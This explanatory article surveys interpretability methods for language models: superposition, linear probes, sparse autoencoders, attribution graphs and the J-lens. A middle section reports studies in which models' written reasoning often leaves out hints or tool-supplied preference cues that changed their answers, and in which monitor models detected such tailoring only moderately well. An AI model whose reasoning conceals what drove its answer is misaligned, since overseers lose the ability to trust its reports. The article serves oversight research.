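# Reading an AI model's internal states to explain and predict what it does

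## What does it mean to look inside a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and scores every word or word-piece in its vocabulary by how well it would fit next. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models. To get from the text to the scores, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability is the study of this intermediate computation. Researchers record activations, work out what some of them stand for, and change them to see whether the model behaves differently.

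They have to do this because no programmer wrote the rules that the model follows. Engineers choose a general structure and the training text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei described such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he took from his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Amodei wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake despite usually being right.

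### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. To process the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the software first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. At this point the list for "Dallas" holds little more than the identity of the token.

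Each layer then reads the current list at a token, computes something from it, and adds the result back in, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it. The running total is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, and a small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that works on each token separately.

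In the example, attention has to carry information about Dallas to the last token, "is", because the model's prediction comes from there. The model also has to get from Dallas to Texas, which the prompt never mentions. Amodei's essay reports that on a question of this form, Anthropic's researchers saw the internal pattern for Dallas trigger one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggered Austin.

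A last step, the unembedding, multiplies the final residual stream by a fixed table of weights W and so produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. If e is the starting list and u₁ to uₙ are the amounts that the n layers added, then, leaving out some rescaling,

final activation = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

scores = W × final activation

The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token (here, ideally "Austin"), adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. Everything a model writes is produced by repeating this loop. Without any layers, the model could guess the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so all its other abilities depend on the layers.

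The unembedding translates the final activation into words, but the model has no such translation for activations in its middle layers. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides a translation for one part of these activations, which the paper calls the J-space. Other methods start from a more general idea about how models store concepts.

### Concepts as directions

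A single number in an activation rarely means much. Some units in early image-recognition models responded to one recognisable thing, such as a car wheel, but most units in language models respond to unrelated words and topics. Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning fixed patterns across many of the numbers at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its current form: an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. An older finding about word vectors also suggested that concepts correspond to directions. Subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". The transformer's design is another reason to expect directions, because most of its arithmetic consists of multiplying by weights and adding,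 which can pick out a direction in one step.

A toy activation of three numbers shows how the measurement works. Suppose the direction for Texas is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the direction for capital city is (0, 0, 1). An activation with Texas at strength 3 and capital city at strength 1 is then

3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 2.4, 1)

We can recover the strength of Texas by taking the dot product of the activation with the Texas direction, which means multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding the results. This gives 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 + 0 × 1 = 3, the original strength. The dot product with the capital-city direction gives 1. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations, does the same calculation with a direction it has learned from examples.

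Both readings are exact because the two directions are perpendicular. Three numbers leave room for only three perpendicular directions, though, and a language model needs far more concepts than its activations have numbers. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the model packs in extra directions that are only nearly perpendicular and puts up with some error. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, write the error out. If concept j has strength zⱼ and direction aⱼ, and bᵢ is the probe for concept i, then

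reading for concept i = sum over all j of zⱼ × (bᵢ · aⱼ)

The term for concept i is the signal, and the other terms are interference. Three numbers can represent four concepts with some interference. For example, the directions could be (1, 1, 1) for Texas, (1, −1, −1) for capital city, (−1, 1, −1) for French and (−1, −1, 1) for rhyme, with each probe equal to its concept's direction divided by three. Each probe then gives 1 for its own concept's direction and −1/3 for each of the others.

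| Concepts present, each at strength 3 | Activation | Texas | Capital city | French | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (3, 3, 3) | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Texas, capital city | (6, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Texas, capital city, French | (3, 3, −3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| All four | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting negative readings to zero removes the error completely when one concept is present. When two or three are present, the readings shrink but still identify the right concepts. When all four are present, the directions cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore depends on few concepts being present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw the same dependence in small networks that they trained to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually all present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it stored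 more than two. Networks without the step that sets negative values to zero never did this.

Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k out of m concepts are present at a time, an activation with on the order of k² × log m numbers is long enough for dot products to read every concept to within a fixed error. For a fixed k, the number of concepts that fit thus grows exponentially with the length of the activation, and real activations have thousands of numbers. The same researchers proved that dot products cannot work with many fewer numbers, whereas a more complicated decoder needs only about k × log(m/k). A concept can therefore be stored along a direction in an activation even when a linear probe cannot read it.

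*Representational Capacity* (2026) cites evidence that large models do this: researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, many times more than there are numbers in its activations. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers decide in advance how many features the algorithm can look for. The fact that so many of the features make sense to a human reader is stronger evidence.

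Whether a model represents a concept as a direction depends on the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong claim is false. Several models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim has plenty of support, but a result for one concept or model may not hold for another. Results also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Circles and curves can still fit the general approach. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) treats them as shapes that span several directions,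 which is compatible with superposition.

### Three meanings of "why"

Asking why a model did something can mean asking what it represented at the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns activations into sentences. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the tool's output mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model had written it.

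Someone using the same words may be asking which representations caused the action. A plan to end on "rabbit" explains the line only if the line would have been different without the plan.

Researchers can also ask how training produced a tendency. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's researchers found training data that had caused it. This explains the habit across many conversations, but not what happened inside the model during any one of them.

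Much confusion in the field comes from using evidence about what a model represents to answer questions about what causes its behavior. Information is decodable from a model if some outside procedure can recover it from the activations. Garg and colleagues define this exactly. A probe g recovers a property z on a set of texts S if |g(f(ℓ)) − z(ℓ)| < ε for every text ℓ in S, where f(ℓ) is the activation for that text and ε is the tolerated error. This definition doesn't involve the model's output. A model uses information if its later computation depends on it, so that changing the information changes what the model does.

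The residual stream is likely to contain information the model doesn't use, because whatever a layer adds stays in the running total until a later layer removes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out. At the end of the Dallas prompt, a probe might well recover that Dallas is a large city, but the answer "Austin" might not depend on that fact. To find out whether it does, researchers have to add or remove a direction while the model runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes such interventions as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour. It adds that the result holds for the range of inputs the researchers tested.

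### Why asking the model is not enough

Asking a model for its reasons is easier than looking inside it, but its explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process forces the two to match. Many models now also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a better record because it comes before the answer and helps to produce it.

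In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that pointed to one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

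Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for an answer from a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% for an expert's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had picked the option itself in an earlier conversation.

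The apparent improvement on the 2025 rates is a poor guide to progress, because the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8% in Young's version and 39% in the original. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. Scoring the same transcripts with a second method also raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but even at the higher rate, DeepSeek-R1 didn't mention the hint in about a quarter of the answers that the hint influenced.

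Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training shapes written reasoning to help the model reach an output that earns a high reward, so details that matter only to an outside reader can drop out. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer tokens, its average score for complete and readable reasoning on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training that rewarded reasoning for containing information about the output recovered 56% of the loss while keeping most of the reduction in length. How much a model's reasoning discloses therefore depends partly on its training, and developers can increase or decrease it.

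### Agents

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code, to finish a task. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes incident investigation among the tasks of overseeing AI systems as they take on longer work with more autonomy.

Such an investigation is harder than explaining a wrong answer to a quiz question, where there is one prompt, one reply and usually a correct reply for comparison. An agent that deletes the wrong file may have taken two hundred steps beforehand. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so the mistake that led to the deletion may be a misread error message near the start, with every later step looking reasonable given the one before. The investigator also has many more activations to search. A model with 96 layers processing 100,000 tokens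 produces 9.6 million, one for each layer at each token. To test a suspected cause, the investigator may have to rerun the task from the suspect step, with the files and websites as they were at that point.

Agents also get much of their information through tools, and their written reasoning is less likely to disclose how information from tools influences their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, wrote 5,000 prompts containing a cue about the user's preferences, such as a political leaning. They put the same cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed the cue, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models tested, it did so less often when the cue came through a tool, with differences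 ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The reasoning was also less likely to disclose the tailoring when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it explicitly. Agents mostly work with raw material like this.

Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, but this did not reliably help. The gap between tool and user-message cues in how often answers followed the cue without saying so narrowed in seven models and widened in four. They also had a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and look for tailored answers. It scored an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When cues came through a tool, giving GPT-5.6-Luna the written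 reasoning as well as the answer did not detectably improve its score, although a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, improved slightly.

The experiment covers only one step of an agent's work, because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and let the model continue from the result. A long task can contain hundreds of tool results, and any of them may affect a later action without appearing in the model's reasoning.

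## How are concepts and mechanisms found in a model's activations?

Information that a model leaves out of its written reasoning may still be in its activations. Researchers looking for something specific, such as signs that a user means harm, can train a linear probe to detect it. If they don't know what to look for, they can use a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into millions of candidate concepts and search those. Neither method shows how the model gets from one concept to the next. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to trace these steps, but each graph covers only a single prompt.

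### Linear probes

Suppose a company wants to know when users ask its chatbot for help with something harmful. It collects a few thousand prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves an activation from each, for example at layer 20 on the last token. A linear probe then learns a list of weights w, as long as the activation, and a single number b:

score = w · a + b

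probability that the prompt is harmful = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here a is the activation. Training adjusts w and b until the probability is close to 1 for the prompts labelled harmful and close to 0 for the rest. The language model doesn't change. The trained probe needs only one dot product per reading, so running it takes very little compute.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and found that the classes a network had learned to tell apart became easier to separate at each deeper layer. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on which layer the researcher probes.

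A probe's accuracy also depends on how much it can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only get such labels right by memorising them. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% at identifying parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. Judging by the 97.2% alone would therefore overstate what ELMo represents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports that more complex probes tend to have a smaller gap between the real task and the random one, which is a reason to prefer linear probes.

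A control with random labels doesn't reveal whether a probe has learned the wrong property. If all the harmless prompts are questions and all the harmful ones are commands, a probe can score perfectly by detecting question marks. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, therefore also requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts.

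Even when a probe detects the right property, the model may not use that property. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a property, because the information may be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

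### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has thought of and collected examples for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the strength of feature i is

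fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where x is the activation, eᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Apart from the ReLU, this is the score of a linear probe, calculated for every feature in the dictionary at once. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions dᵢ and a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average, over a large number of activations:

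‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by using tiny strengths and very long directions. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features on each token.

The toy activation (1.8, 2.4, 1), which contains Texas at strength 3 and capital city at strength 1, shows why the penalty helps. A dictionary with those two directions, each of length 1, rebuilds the activation exactly at a penalty of (3 + 1)λ = 4λ. A dictionary with one direction for each of the three numbers also rebuilds it exactly, but at a penalty of (1.8 + 2.4 + 1)λ = 5.2λ. A single feature for this exact mixture of Texas and capital city would have the lowest penalty, about 3.2λ. No dictionary can include a feature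 for every mixture of concepts, but a large one can include features for common mixtures. This is probably one reason why features are often more specific than the concepts a person would choose.

The features have no labels after training. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what the texts have in common. To check a label, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well it matched text on which the feature was active. A feature can score well on this test and still miss most mentions of its concept, because the test only covers text where the feature was active. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has used a stricter check that includes text where the feature is inactive and has a language model predict the feature's strength from the label.

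The results from Claude 3 Sonnet attracted wide attention in 2024 because researchers had until then mostly tried the method on small models. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, the largest with 34 million features. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. There were features for sarcasm, security flaws in code, and deception. Strengthening the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge in its answers, whatever the question. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into a feature for deception, because a model can represent the concept of lying when it isn't lying itself.

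The autoencoders also accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have missed up to 35%. They used fewer than 300 features on an average token. In the largest dictionary, roughly 12 million features were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the other 65% or so were never active.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four current designs on artificial data with known true features. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of these features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers have turned to practical tasks to judge whether sparse autoencoders work.

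### The DeepMind results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could detect harmful intent better than linear probes. They used Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with downloadable weights, and about 4,000 training prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked the model to do something like count the words in it. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and ways of disguising prompts from those in training.

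On the final test, an ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do well because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have fewer opportunities to learn quirks of its training prompts than one that can use every number in an activation.

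Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, performance fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. After these and other disappointing results, the team stopped prioritizing research on sparse autoencoders, though it kept them as one tool among several.

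In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that used autoencoder features with classifiers that used the activations directly. They tested both on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The feature-based classifiers did not outperform the others, even with scarce data or wrong labels. Their blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how early successes for the autoencoders kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough method to compare against.

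Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the DeepMind test measured. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better detectors, because a detector that relies on a few concepts doesn't necessarily work better on new data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but such a large gap suggested that the autoencoder hadn't found the right concepts. The experiment is good evidence against using features to detect harmful intent, but weaker evidence about how well features describe what the model represents.

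Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defended autoencoders more broadly, pointing out that the failures came from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model more flattering. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage on such tasks because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, but it can list concepts that nobody thought to look for. In the DeepMind project, for example, the team noticed a feature for question marks among those that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and found that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's success.

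Kantamneni and colleagues weakened this defence by finding similar flaws in datasets without an autoencoder. They trained a linear probe and then looked at which ordinary texts gave it the highest scores. But their method needs a labelled dataset to train the probe on. The case for learned features is strongest when a researcher has no particular concept in mind, and so no labels, as when asking what a model represents at the end of a line of poetry.

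### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how they influence one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes a way to trace these influences for a single prompt.

The first step is to build a replacement model, in which learned features replace the model's MLPs, the small networks that process each token separately. A cross-layer transcoder supplies these features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activation it reads, a transcoder reads the input to the MLPs and predicts their output. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. As before, training minimizes the error plus a penalty on active features, but the error is now summed over all the layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest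 transcoder had 30 million features.

On an 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases. This test left out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. Because of this mismatch, the researchers correct the replacement when they study a single prompt. They add an error term at each layer and token, equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way inside.

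With attention fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum, and the graph shows its parts. The nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the value

edge from s to t = strength of s × weight from s to t

and the input to t is the sum of all the edges that lead into it. To take made-up numbers, a feature that promotes the answer "Austin" might receive 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a Texas feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a feature for naming a capital, and 0.3 from error terms, for a total of 2.6. The graph would explain most of that input, but the 0.3 would have no explanation, because error terms have no labels and no edges leading into them.

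The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. An automatic step removes the nodes that matter least, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they strengthen or suppress features in that model and check whether its output changes as expected from the graph.

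### Four cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their simplest case is the Dallas question, for which the graph contained the route through Texas that Amodei described. To test this route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so the Texas step did influence the answer. The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model also used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

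In another case, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Suppressing it at other tokens had no effect. The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. This is strong evidence of planning in these poems, but the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word it planned.

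When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its account of its method did not match the mechanism found in its activations. It used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together they gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found the same two routes in the graph for this longer conversation. The model had learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, which is not how it learned to add.

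The same last-digit feature was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a list of academic references, where it helped the model predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared. A researcher with a probe for addition might never have thought to try the probe on a reference list.

The last case concerns invented answers. Michael Batkin is a made-up or obscure name, so Claude 3.5 Haiku says it doesn't know when someone asks which sport he plays. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any conversation with a user. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these familiarity features activate and the model answers "Basketball". When they artificially activated the familiarity features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

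This mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. The familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly, the model declined to answer. The activity of these features explains why the model answered at all, but the explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change the output, and activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline.

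### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases all come from that quarter, and even for those prompts the graphs cover only a small part of what the model computed. When the method works, an experienced user can see the overall picture in one or two hours, though testing it takes longer.

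A common reason for failure is that the method takes attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns. Error terms can be just as damaging. When the researchers asked the model for malware in a message written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the request were error terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. Investigators looking for misuse or deception are likely to meet unusual text like this.

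A graph can also be wrong about a mechanism it appears to show. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, and found a correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in both the corrected replacement and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later and then drifted further apart with each layer. Long chains of influence therefore need more checking than short ones. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published work on both problems: a method for adding explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, and a small worked example of how transcoders come to misrepresent a mechanism.

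A mechanism confirmed on one prompt may not carry over to another. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) describes an experiment in which models were given three facts about which points in a network were connected, and only the fact they had to read varied. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, the researchers then edited an early activation so that the model read a different fact from the one in its instructions. The same attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) responded to different facts and affected later parts of the model differently. Knowing what a component did in one task is therefore not enough to predict what it will do in the next. An agent's task changes from step to step, so an investigator may need a new graph at every step that matters.

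### Use in 2026

All three tools are still in use. Linear probes remain the usual choice when researchers know what they want to detect and have labelled examples. Researchers use them to check for benchmark questions in training data, monitor models for harmful requests, and forecast errors. The DeepMind results strengthened the case for probes by showing that one that needs little compute can work well on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

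Sparse autoencoders are now used mainly for exploration. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) adapts them to long conversations by building one graph per turn. In one test, a chatbot's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) had 12 paragraphs, each with a different rule. The researchers sent eight questions, each meant to trigger one rule, and measured how much of the influence on the reply came from each paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share was higher than with a neutral question in all eight cases. The test was easy, since Claude had written the rules to be distinct and the questions to match them. Rules in real system prompts overlap and conflict, which is when a developer would most want to know which rule the model followed.

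Researchers outside Anthropic now use attribution graphs too. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, builds them for models that have ready-made transcoders, and lets users change features to test what they find. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin used Google's transcoders for its Gemma 3 models to map which features tend to be active together across a million tokens of text. They studied how a whole model is organised rather than how it produces a particular answer. Labelling is still slow, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes using language models to do it. Anthropic's J-lens avoids the labelling problem by describing an activation with words from the model's own vocabulary.

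## What is Claude's J-space, and what can be read from it?

Each token in Claude's vocabulary has a direction in the model's activations that makes Claude more likely to produce that token, either next or later. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds these directions, and the J-space is the part of an activation that a few of them can account for. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced both in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They were looking for what the model could put into words if asked, and found that it also depends on the same directions when it works through several steps without writing them down.

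### How the J-lens works

The model's later layers change a middle-layer activation before the last step, which multiplies the result by the table W. The J-lens replaces those later layers with one fixed table of numbers.

To find the table for layer ℓ, suppose we add a small change δ to the activation h on one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation on that token and, through attention, on later tokens too. If δ is small enough, the effect is close to proportional:

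change in final activation ≈ J × δ

change in scores ≈ W × J × δ

J is a Jacobian matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final activation changes per unit change in the j-th number of h.

This J is correct only for one prompt and one pair of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed it on 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. They averaged over the samples, over the token that received the change, and over that token and all later ones as the place where the effect appeared. The average, Jℓ, is the fixed table for layer ℓ. To read an activation, they calculate

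scores = W × rescale(Jℓ × h)

where "rescale" is an adjustment that the model itself makes before its last step. Sorting the scores gives a list of words. Apart from the rescaling, the score for a word is the dot product of h with one row of W × Jℓ, and that row is the word's J-lens direction. The J-lens therefore works like a linear probe for every token in the vocabulary, except that nobody has to collect labelled examples.

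Averaging across texts separates what a direction represents from how the model uses it in a particular text. For example, if a direction represents spiders and the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, adding a little of the direction mainly raises the score of "8". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it raises "8" by 0.9 and "spider" by 0.1, while in each of nine other texts it raises "spider" by 0.3 and doesn't change "8". The averages over all ten texts are 0.28 for "spider" and 0.09 for "8", so the lens correctly labels the direction "spider".

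The result is still an approximation, because it treats a whole activation as if it were a small change and assumes the later layers do roughly the same thing in every context.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers had been reading middle layers as words for years before the J-lens. The logit lens multiplies W by the middle activation directly, as if no layers remained. This works fairly well near the end of the model, where the remaining layers add little to the running total, but badly in earlier layers. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to predict the model's actual output.

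The J-lens, logit lens and tuned lens gave different results on a question whose answer was the colour of Mars. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. The J-lens's top word was "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, and "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, so it did not show the intermediate step through Mars.

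Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explained the tuned lens's problem in one of three commentaries that Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The tuned lens uses a correction trained on outputs, which learns what usually follows from an activation, including everything the later layers compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation currently contains.

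Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each of which required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the concept most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It beat both other lenses with as few as 10 text samples. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but that is an acceptable weakness in a tool meant to show the steps before the answer.

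*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, an outside test on an OpenAI model from 2019, found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the older logit lens did at all 11 layers. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text samples instead of 30 barely helped. The J-lens isn't meant for ranking the final answer, but it also did worse on a task where the theory behind the J-lens predicts an advantage. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how small a model can be and still have a J-space.

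### Defining the J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a large enough combination of J-lens directions could reproduce any activation. To make the J-space a distinct part of the activation, Gurnee and colleagues limit how many directions can be combined. A point belongs to the J-space if it is a sum of at most k J-lens directions, each multiplied by a non-negative number. They usually set k at 25 or less, because beyond about 25 directions, adding another typically improved the match to the activation no more than adding a random direction would. The J-space part of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it.

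The J-lens directions serve as a dictionary, like the features of a sparse autoencoder, but they come with labels. They cover much less, however. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Its contents made sense only between about layer 38 and layer 92. They were mostly noise in earlier layers and just the next token in later ones.

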